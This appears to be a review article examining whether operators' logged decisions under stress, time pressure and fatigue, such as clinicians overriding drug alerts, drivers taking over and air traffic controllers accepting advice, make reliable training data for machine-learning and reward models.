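# Reliability of human feedback collected from operators under stress and time pressure

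## How operators' decisions become training data

Operator feedback is any rating, correction, override, dismissal or takeover that a person makes while doing a job and that a computer system records. Examples include a physician closing a warning, a driver taking the wheel back from an automated car, and a security analyst marking an alarm as false. Developers use these records to adjust the systems and, increasingly, to train them. This practice assumes that the operator had information the system lacked. But operators are often tired, interrupted and short of time, so it is an open question whether the decisions they make in that state are reliable training data.

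### From click to training example

Suppose a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center orders ibuprofen for a woman whose record lists a pregnancy. The hospital's software interrupts with a warning that anti-inflammatory drugs of this type are unsafe in pregnancy. The doctor clicks to override the warning and keep the order, and the click goes into a log.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, turned two years of such clicks into training data. Each appearance of an alert became one row of a table, with 2,689 facts such as the patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results, and a final column for the outcome. That column recorded only whether the user accepted the alert, so overriding it, cancelling it and taking no action all became "not accepted". The table had 2,991,823 rows from 18,397 users,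 who accepted the alert in 12.3% of cases.

The best model trained on this table scored 0.919 on a standard measure of ranking. Given a random accepted alert and a random unaccepted one, it would rate the accepted one as more likely to be accepted about 92% of the time. The model therefore predicts clicks well, but the score does not measure whether the clicks were right. Two of the rules that the team extracted illustrate the difference. One was to stop the pregnancy warning on the postpartum ward, where the patients have already given birth, and the hospital had made the same change itself in August 2020. Another was to stop showing a critical alert about suicidal symptoms to staff logged in under a particular behavioural-health department. Clinicians rejected that rule because the login department had no bearing on the patient's safety and the pattern of ignored alerts suggested that the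 staff needed re-education. Both rules came from the same data by the same process, and the outcome column does not show which one is sound.

### What each kind of decision reveals

A rating is the most deliberate kind of feedback. The operator scores an output, say from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a single score has no fixed reference, so raters must apply their own scale consistently from case to case. A comparison provides its own reference, but each answer carries little information. Neither kind of rating shows what a better output would have looked like.

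When an operator replaces a machine's output, the correction is evidence that this person preferred the replacement at that moment, but weaker evidence that the replacement was good. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks and stepped in when they saw fit. The researchers scored every action against a reference controller trained separately for each task. The corrections were worse than the reference controller's actions and worse than the demonstrations people gave of the same tasks. Some of the mismatch arose because the person had a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

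An override, a decision to reject or ignore a machine's recommendation, is easy to log but can be misread. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, physicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is not yet a disagreement with the alert. Acceptance can also be misread. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes many physicians who dropped an order after an alert and then placed it again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

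Asking operators for their reasons often yields little useful information. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.23 million alert overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. Physicians had selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and 68% of the 13,461 explanations they typed in were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Yet when two assessors checked 307 overrides against the patients' records, they judged 79% appropriate. A good decision can have a worthless explanation, so a developer who discarded every override with a nonsense reason would also discard many good decisions.

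Dismissing a warning closes it as needing no action. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when the warning conflicted with their own assessment, when it interrupted urgent care, when they were not on the responsible team, or when colleagues were already evaluating the patient for sepsis. Only the first reason is a judgment about the warning's accuracy. Coding schemes often omit such distinctions. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* codes any alert that led to a clinical action as 1 and any that was acknowledged, deferred or dismissed as 0. That is reasonable for measuring how often alerts prompt action, but using these codes as training labels would treat a deferred alert the same as an incorrect one.

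A takeover is the moment a driver or other operator takes control from an automated system. It shows that the person was no longer willing to let the machine continue, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers can only estimate what the machine would have done next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, distinguishes protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover a task. A driver who brakes because the view is blocked has marked a possible danger, while one who steers around an obstacle has also shown a way past it. If the log records only "human took control", developers can't tell which kind of takeover occurred.

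Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all these signals as choices from a set of options, made by someone who usually picks the better one. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. They apply this reasoning even to someone who hits the switch "in a state of panic". The inference depends on guessing correctly which options the person had, and they warn that a wrong guess can make the learned goals worse. Under time pressure, a doctor may be choosing between reading a pop-up and getting back to the patient, while a developer assumes the choice was between a safe and an unsafe prescription.

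### Three ways of learning from the record

The most direct method is to train a model to predict the decision, as Liu and colleagues did. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained models on physicians' responses to 6,453 prescriptions that had set off alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The inputs included the identity of the physician and the department, so a model could do well partly by learning their habits. They proposed that the software withhold an alert, or show it without interrupting, whenever the model predicts that the physician will reject it. Physicians can't respond to an alert they never see, so a mistaken suppression is hard to discover from later data. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and found ten studies. Two of them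 predicted users' responses, and no hospital had put either model into use.

A second method is to imitate the correction. The developer records what the operator did in each situation and trains the model so that it is likely to do the same in similar situations. The developer does not have to explain why the operator acted, but the model copies clumsy corrections as faithfully as skilled ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead use corrections to guide a robot's early exploration. The robot earns a bonus for actions taken during a human correction, and the bonus loses influence as people step in less often. What the robot finally learns depends on its success at the task, so this approach only works where something other than the operator can measure success.

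The third method is to fit a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score outputs, whose scores then train another model. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. In training, the developer starts with recorded choices and searches for the scores that make them most probable. Jeon and colleagues multiply the difference by a number, β, that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, the person almost never errs.

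Once the reward model is ready, developers use its scores to train a second model, and people compare some of that model's new outputs. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe this cycle in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* and observe that researchers have studied the labelling step much less than the algorithms around it. Operators' decisions on the job can also enter the cycle. Jeon and colleagues interpret switching a robot off as a comparison in which the operator preferred the interrupted course of action to the uninterrupted one.

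### Why developers want this data

Using operators' logged decisions as training data saves the cost of hiring labellers. The Vanderbilt log held nearly three million cases labelled this way. The alternative is the reviewed label, a later judgment on a case, made with more time or evidence and used as a reference. In Riyadh, the assessors produced 307 reviewed labels, compared with more than four million logged overrides.

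The people recorded in the log are also experts whom a developer would otherwise have to pay, and they are deciding real cases, including unusual ones that a committee would not think to examine. Vanderbilt had already spent six months of 2020 cleaning up its alerts with 28 clinicians, but human review had still missed 22% of the changes that Liu and colleagues found helpful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a general move from fixed alert rules towards systems that learn from clinicians' responses, and these advantages help explain it.

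### Four defects

Operational feedback can contain random or directional errors, arrive late, or be missing. Random errors are independent between operators and tend to cancel when many judgments are combined. Directional errors lean the same way across operators, so collecting more data does not remove them.

Suppose 11 operators independently answer the same yes-or-no question, each with probability $p$ of being right, and the majority answer becomes the label. The label is correct when at least six of them are right:

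$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

If 11 operators label an item and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If pressure makes everyone less careful, so that each is right only 55% of the time, the majority's accuracy drops to about 63%, but using 101 such operators would raise it to about 84%. If pressure instead pushes each operator's accuracy down to 40%, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. When each operator is right less than half the time, adding operators makes the label less likely to be correct while making it look better supported.

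Fitting a model to thousands of similar cases has much the same averaging effect as having 11 doctors answer each alert, so the arithmetic applies even though hospitals don't do the latter. It also applies to reward models. When raters become noisier, the gaps between scores shrink, but their order stays the same, given enough comparisons. A shared bias can change the order. Suppose hurried raters all give one extra point to outputs with some surface feature. An output that has the feature and deserves to lose by half a point will instead lead by half a point and win about 62% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of the wrong score more precise. The basic formula also does not account for the possibility that raters' preferences shift with their condition.

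Two well-known habits bias operators' decisions in opposite directions. One is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many, most of them irrelevant or false, and so become more likely to reject them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one academic health system whose inpatient software interrupted staff 53,106 times a month. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of drug-allergy alerts in 2023. Many of those overrides were probably justified, since 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received. Physicians there also said that they often anticipate such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as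 the default. When operators override nearly every alert, the log barely shows which overrides they thought about.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available evidence contradicts it. This is a problem for training because the developer receives the machine's mistakes marked as approved by a human.

Delay affects which moment the feedback gets attached to. In the robot experiment, people took over after progress had stalled or reversed for a while, and the robot's action at the instant of takeover looked about as good as its actions at other times. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models this delay as the supervisor's tolerance for error. Supervisors step in when accumulated error crosses their threshold, so more tolerant supervisors step in later, though a critical error can trigger an immediate response. If the training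 method treats everything before the takeover as acceptable, the steps that caused the trouble enter the data as good examples. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) therefore treats the timing of a takeover as part of data collection, and uses completed takeovers to adjust when the robot requests the next one.

The last defect is that feedback is missing when operators are busiest. When gaps cluster in the worst hours, the model is trained mostly on data from quiet ones, whereas evenly spread gaps would do little more than reduce the amount of data. Many systems also do not record that feedback is missing. *MILE* (2025) describes two earlier robot-learning methods that use the robot's own actions as training targets whenever nobody intervenes. These methods therefore treat a lack of intervention as approval, even if the supervisor was looking elsewhere. For the same reason, a falling number of takeovers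 is poor evidence of progress unless someone also counts the failures, as *Physical AI* also cautions.

Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, traced errors from hurried labellers through to the trained model, which few researchers have done. Eighteen volunteers labelled pictures of cats and dogs, with four seconds for each screen of one, three, six or nine pictures. Once the classifier had learned a little, it pre-selected a label for every picture. Any label the volunteer left unchanged went back into training as the volunteer's answer, even if the volunteer hadn't had time to check it. As the number of pictures per screen rose, the labels became less accurate, and the classifier did steadily worse on a separate set of test pictures. It also fell further behind a copy trained on the same sequences with perfect answers. When the software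 showed volunteers only the pictures the classifier was unsure about, on average 62% of them, the classifier's test accuracy stayed roughly level as the load grew. The experiment used a toy task and a simple classifier.

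## What stress, time pressure and fatigue do to expert judgment

The harm pressure does to a training signal depends largely on whether the errors it adds are random or biased in one direction. Researchers have mostly studied time pressure, acute stress, fatigue and long watches separately, and their effects differ. A simple model of a single decision helps to distinguish these effects.

### A model of a hurried decision

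The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory decisions in 1978, treats a choice between two answers as a noisy running total of evidence. The total starts at zero. Each moment of attention adds random noise plus a little evidence that, on average, favours the correct answer. The average rate at which evidence builds up is the drift, $v$. When the total reaches $+a$, the person gives the correct answer, and when it reaches $-a$, the wrong one. Drift is high when the case is easy or the person knows the subject well. A cautious person sets the boundaries far apart. With the noise set to 1,

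$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2va}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va)$$

With a drift of 1 and the boundary at 1, a decision takes 0.76 units of time on average and is wrong 12% of the time. If the person hurries by halving the boundary to 0.5, the mean time drops to 0.23 and the error rate rises to 27%. Someone who starts out very cautious loses much less accuracy by hurrying. Moving the boundary from 3 to 2 saves about a third of the time, but errors rise only from 0.2% to 1.8%. The model therefore predicts that the damage from hurrying will range from almost none to serious.

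Poor evidence can produce as many mistakes as haste. If the boundary stays at 1 but the drift falls to 0.5, the error rate is again 27%, but the average decision takes 0.92 units of time, four times as long as under haste. This difference in decision time is one reason some developers want to use response times in training.

So far the errors are random. If 11 hurried operators, each wrong 27% of the time, vote on a case, the majority is right about 95% of the time. The result is different when operators expect a particular answer before they look. Let the total start at $z$ instead of zero, where a positive $z$ is a head start towards the correct answer and a negative one a head start towards the wrong answer:

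$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1-e^{-2v(a+z)}}{1-e^{-4va}}$$

After many false alarms, an analyst's total might start 0.25 units towards "dismiss". With a drift of 1 and boundaries at ±1, the analyst wrongly dismisses 21% of real alarms and wrongly escalates 6% of false ones. If time pressure narrows the boundaries to ±0.5, those error rates rise to 54% and 10%. The analyst's expectation is no stronger than before, but a hurried analyst gathers less evidence that could overcome it. Time pressure can therefore lead analysts who share a mild expectation to err in the same direction. If 11 of these hurried analysts vote on a real alarm, the majority is right only about 38% of the time.

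### Time pressure

Two experiments found that residents, doctors in specialist training, made less accurate diagnoses under time pressure. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 42 senior residents at three Saudi hospitals into two groups. Everyone diagnosed eight written cases on a computer, and after each case one group saw a message that they were behind schedule. That group scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, while the other scored 0.51. In *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with 75 residents and found a smaller difference in accuracy. The residents under time pressure also reported more stress and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses.

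Other experiments found no loss of accuracy under time pressure. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, told 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to work through 20 written cases either quickly or slowly. The quick group was 18 seconds faster per case and just as accurate. In an earlier Saudi experiment, reported in Alqahtani's doctoral thesis, coloured bars on the screen gave 18 of 37 residents the impression that they were running late. They barely sped up, and their accuracy did not change.

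| Experiment | Seconds per case, hurried and unhurried | Accuracy, hurried and unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2016 | 96 and 152 | 0.33 and 0.51 |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2018 | 86 and 182 | 0.44 and 0.53 |
| Monteiro and colleagues | 55 and 73 | no difference |
| Alqahtani, straightforward cases | 97 and 108 | 0.80 and 0.81 |
| Alqahtani, complex cases | 191 and 205 | 0.25 and 0.26 |

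Doctors lost at least a third of their time in the two experiments that found harm, and a quarter or less in the others. That fits the model, but lost time can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 residents lost more time than the 2016 residents and their accuracy fell less. Knowledge probably matters too. A doctor who does not recognise a disease gains little from another minute with the case, which would explain why the residents did so badly on complex cases with or without time pressure. Alqahtani and colleagues suggested, after looking back at their 2016 data, that time pressure hurts doctors of intermediate expertise on cases that are not too difficult. They did not set out to test this, so it remains a hypothesis.

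Time pressure can also stop people from using information available to them. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions without help or a time limit, then answered them again with a search tool for medical literature. Without the tool, they got about a third right, roughly what they would get by guessing among three options. With it, they got 65% right under low time pressure, 55% under medium and 41% under high. The tool was equally good in all three groups, but the group under high time pressure benefited only about a third as much as the group under low.

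This is a problem for models trained on logged decisions. The Vanderbilt table paired each response to an alert with thousands of recorded facts, but a hurried doctor may have looked at very few of them. A model trained on such a table can learn to associate certain laboratory results with an override even when the doctor never opened them.

A quick decision is not in itself a sign of error. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States worked at their own pace, taking an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. The comparison was within each resident, so the difference does not merely reflect better doctors being faster. The likely explanation is that residents finish easy cases quickly and get them right. In the model, drift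 varies from case to case, and low-drift cases are both slower and more error-prone. A deadline, by contrast, lowers the boundary on every case, including the hard ones.

The residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but those with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than the rest. A developer would therefore gain almost no accuracy by giving more weight to the most confident doctors.

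### Acute stress

Acute stress is the body's short-term response to a threat or demand, and it can occur without a deadline. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that it impairs working memory (the ability to hold information in mind) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or rules). An operator needs both to follow several alarms at once.

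The effects on what people choose are much less consistent. Starcke and Brand (2012), in *Decision-making under stress*, reviewed the early experiments and noted that the brain regions behind sound decisions are sensitive to stress. This makes an effect on choices plausible but doesn't predict its direction. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two days each and found that stress from holding a hand in icy water (the cold pressor test) did not change how they gambled. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants chose the risky option less often after stress, which conflicts with a later meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand.

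Researchers have also tested whether stress makes people more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 studies and found no consistent effect. The pooled effect was −0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.20, so a moderate effect is still possible. The experiments do not support a general rule, such as "stress makes people reckless", that a developer could use to correct stressed operators' labels.

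Simulated emergencies are closer to operators' work, and stress more often harms performance in them. *Influence of emotions on clinical performance in acute care* covers nine studies in simulated or teaching settings, five of which linked negative emotions such as anxiety to worse performance. In one, paramedic trainees under high stress calculated drug doses less accurately than those under low stress. In another, anaesthetists scored lower on skills such as teamwork and decision-making in a simulated resuscitation with added stressors than in one without. But *Association between cortisol levels and performance in clinical simulation*, a review of studies that measured a stress hormone, also lists benefits, including better advanced life support and better retention of knowledge. It names previous experience and assigned role among the factors that determine whether stress helps or harms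 performance.

Threat shifts police officers' decisions more clearly in one direction, toward shooting. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrical knife. The electrical knife made officers more anxious, and they fired at the suspect earlier. Officers underestimated the distance to the suspect in both conditions, and their estimates did not change with the threat. The researchers concluded that anxiety had changed how threatening a given distance felt. *Shoot or don't shoot?* tested 36 officers with video suspects who either fired or surrendered, while a cannon that could shoot small plastic bullets at the officers was switched on or off. Anxious officers were more inclined to shoot.

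In the knife experiment, some officers fired, while others only said when they would fire. The threat led to earlier shots only among those who actually fired. Asking operators afterwards what they would have done may therefore hide the shift that a developer wants to measure. It may also produce a better label if the machine should learn the calm answer.

### Fatigue and the parole judges

Most research on tired experts concerns decision fatigue, a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*). The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned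 to about 65% after a food break. Danziger's team inferred that tired judges fall back on the safe answer of refusing parole. For a developer collecting feedback, a similar effect would bias judgments heavily in one direction, and the bias would vary with how long operators had worked since a break.

The inference depends on cases being heard in a nearly random order, which Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed the same year. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they lose more often at any hour. Andreas Glöckner added in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so if a judge avoids starting long cases just before a break, the share of favourable rulings will fall as the break approaches even if the judge is not tired. His simulations suggested that the true effect was smaller than reported.

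Studies of decision fatigue in healthcare had the same weakness. In most of them, the late patients may differ from the early ones. Researchers could also define fatigue and its effects in many ways after seeing the data, which makes it easier to find a pattern that fits. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, list reports that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled about 40% of the first patients in a half-day for an operation and about 20% of the last. In about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline, the nurses' decisions became more cautious the longer they had gone without a break (*Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, 2019).

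Andersson and colleagues designed a test to avoid both problems. They used 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, and fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They assumed that fatigue makes gathering information harder, so a tired nurse gathers less and relies more on prior expectations. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own usual urgency rating for the type of complaint, and would also choose higher ratings, because a high rating is the safe way to end an inquiry early.

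The main comparison used the early afternoon, when shifts overlap. On average, morning-shift nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had been at work for 36 minutes and had taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. Across 9,648 calls, the morning-shift nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher than the afternoon-shift nurses' on a scale from 0 to 4. Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. The team also compared calls just before and just after breaks and found small differences in the opposite direction to the predictions. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

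In the same data, the share of calls rated most urgent also rose over the day, a pattern that earlier researchers had attributed to fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. But callers' problems also change over the day, and clinics close, which could also explain the rise. A developer who discounted the evening labels on the assumption that the nurses were tired would have lost many of the most urgent cases.

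This is stronger evidence than the parole study, at least about ordinary shifts. It is less informative about exhaustion, because the team inferred fatigue from time worked rather than asking the nurses how tired they felt, and the main comparison left out night shifts. The team also measured which ratings nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right, so extra mistakes in both directions could have gone unnoticed. The result is still evidence against a large move towards caution or habit within a normal working day.

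### Long watches

People who monitor a radar screen or an automated system may wait an hour for anything to happen, which strains attention differently from constant work such as answering calls on a nurse helpline. Psychologists call the resulting decline the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, after radar operators on long patrols had missed signs of submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it made a rare double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Most of the decline came early, well before a normal shift would end.

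Later researchers separated two causes. Watchers can become worse at telling a signal from the background, which corresponds to lower drift in the model, or less willing to report one, which corresponds to a starting point closer to "nothing there". The second change is reasonable when signals are rare, as they are in baggage screening. Either change produces more missed signals, so combining the records of several tired watchers will not cancel the error.

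Missed signals also don't appear in a log. A doctor who overrides an alert has to click something, but a supervisor who fails to notice a robot's mistake does nothing. Some developers count doing nothing as approval, as in the robot-learning methods described earlier. Late in a long watch, a growing share of the robot's mistakes therefore go unnoticed and enter the training data marked as acceptable.

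### When experts decide well at speed

Gary Klein, a psychologist who began interviewing fire commanders in the 1980s, argued that experts under pressure often decide without weighing options. The commanders usually recognised a fire as a familiar type, and a workable action came to mind with it. They imagined how the action would play out and gave the order if they saw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. In the drift-diffusion model, it resembles a very high drift, which lets a person decide quickly without lowering the boundary much. The evidence is mostly commanders' own accounts of past incidents, so it is better evidence of how they decide than of how often they are right.

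Monteiro and colleagues found that emergency physicians diagnosed 71% of cases correctly in 54 seconds each, while residents diagnosed 43% correctly in 65 seconds. Interruptions slowed the doctors by about eight seconds but did not make them less accurate. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* reports that emergency physicians under time pressure worked faster and were not significantly less likely to list the expected diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, but with only about 40 physicians, the study could have missed a real effect. The way the researchers framed the case did make a significant difference.

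In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of intuition, set out two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgment. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighting often meets both conditions, since a commander can see within minutes whether the water is working. Overriding a drug alert often fails the second condition, because the patient may go home before any harm appears, or the harm may have several possible causes. A doctor can therefore override thousands of alerts and become fast and confident without becoming more accurate. An operator's years of service are a poor measure of label quality unless the operator also learned how the cases turned out.

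### How consistent experts are with themselves

Even a rested expert may answer the same question differently on another day. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst that tested this on 16 air traffic controllers and trainees in Ireland. The participants first guided aircraft through short simulated scenarios, each with one pair on course to pass too close together. About three weeks later they repeated the scenarios, rotated and with new place names, while a computer offered advice. In half of the cases the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and in the other half it gave a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers believed all the advice came from automation, and none reported recognising a replay.

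The controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. Westin reports that they rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 replays, but the described procedure, 16 advised scenarios for each of 16 controllers, would give only 128 such replays. The percentage is therefore safer to quote than the count.

A rough calculation shows how much inconsistency a figure like this could represent. Suppose a person has a settled answer to a yes-or-no question but departs from it with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. Two answers agree with probability

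$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

If they agree 75% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is about 15%, and about one label in seven would then differ from the controller's settled view even without unusual pressure. But turning down advice is not the same as solving the problem differently. Some controllers may have disliked being advised or found a better solution since the first round.

Controllers accepted 75% of all advice in complex traffic and 57% in simple traffic. They rated colleagues' solutions well below their own in simple traffic, but the gap narrowed in complex traffic. Westin suggests that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, an acceptance in complex traffic is weaker evidence that the advice was good. Because controllers accept more advice in those conditions, a model trained on their acceptances would learn that its advice is best when traffic is most complex.

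In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up study with 14 Swedish controllers and trainees. The nine trainees rejected 22% of the advice modelled on their own solutions, close to the Irish rate, though that was only four rejections. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, which would look like near-perfect approval in a training set, but some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

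In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) measured consistency by having 14 people solve the same disguised conflict four times without any advice. The earliest and latest interventions were three or four seconds apart for two people and 22 to 35 seconds apart for six others, in a scenario where the aircraft would come too close after 104 seconds. The time at which a person intervenes is therefore a noisy measure of when they think a situation has become unacceptable.

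The controllers' solutions looked more or less consistent depending on how the researchers described them. Eight of the 14 controllers redirected each of the two aircraft twice, but eight of the 14 always produced the same traffic pattern, with the same aircraft passing behind the other, whichever one they redirected. In the follow-up paper, Westin and colleagues classified the same kind of data by whether the controller sent the redirected aircraft behind the other or in front of it. Seven always chose behind, four always chose in front, and three did each twice. If a log recorded only which aircraft each controller redirected, most of them would look erratic, even though many had a settled way of working that would be visible in the resulting traffic patterns.

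## Hospital medication alerts: learning from doctors' overrides

A log of drug alerts can contain even less information about how doctors work than a list of redirected aircraft contains about how air traffic controllers work. It often records little beyond the prescription, the warning and the doctor's click. Several teams have still used these clicks to train software that selects which warnings doctors see.

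### Why doctors override most alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules about factors such as dose, age, kidney function, allergies and other drugs the patient is taking. If the order breaks a rule, the software shows either an active alert, which interrupts the doctor with a box to close, or a passive alert, which puts a line of text beside the order and lets the doctor carry on.

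The rules use only a few facts about the patient, so they fire often. At the two hospitals in Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. In the Alabama data that Masud and colleagues analysed, for example, only 9.7% of allergy alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest were for a related drug, such as codeine for someone whose record lists morphine. In 52% of all the allergy alerts, the patient had already received the drug since the allergy went into the record. Hospitals could switch such rules off, but concern about legal liability discourages them.

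Prescribers in Alabama overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. These responses would give a model trained on them almost no evidence that a history of anaphylaxis matters more than a history of itching.

### Workload, complexity and repetition

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it.

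The team analysed records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 326,000 alerts for drug interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

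Clinicians who had more patients or appointments in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. However, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment (95% interval 18% to 40%). It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The drug alerts showed a similar but weaker pattern, partly because acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

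The workload result does not show that haste is harmless. An annual total measures how much someone worked for the organisation, not how rushed they were when an alert appeared, and the team had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also compared clinicians with one another, not the same clinician on busy and quiet days. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment accepted more reminders, which fits the overload explanation badly. The team suspected an unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients, such as how many drugs they took.

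The evidence against desensitisation is weaker, because Ancker and colleagues could follow only six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. They also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

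Their figures on repeated alerts are the most useful for anyone training on such a log. About a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats, and clinicians who overrode the first alert in a series overrode later ones 99.9% of the time. Ten overrides of the same warning for the same patient may therefore reflect only one decision, and if that decision was a hasty mistake, averaging over the repeats will not correct it.

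Ancker and colleagues did not check whether any of the overrides were appropriate. They acknowledged that many overrides are, because clinicians know things about the patient that aren't in the record. Their results therefore show what makes clinicians less likely to accept alerts, but cannot show what makes them override alerts wrongly.

### What reviewers found in the charts

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 382 passive alerts in one emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patients' records to judge whether each alert suited the patient's condition and whether the doctor had responded appropriately. They found that only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate, while 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate.

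| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

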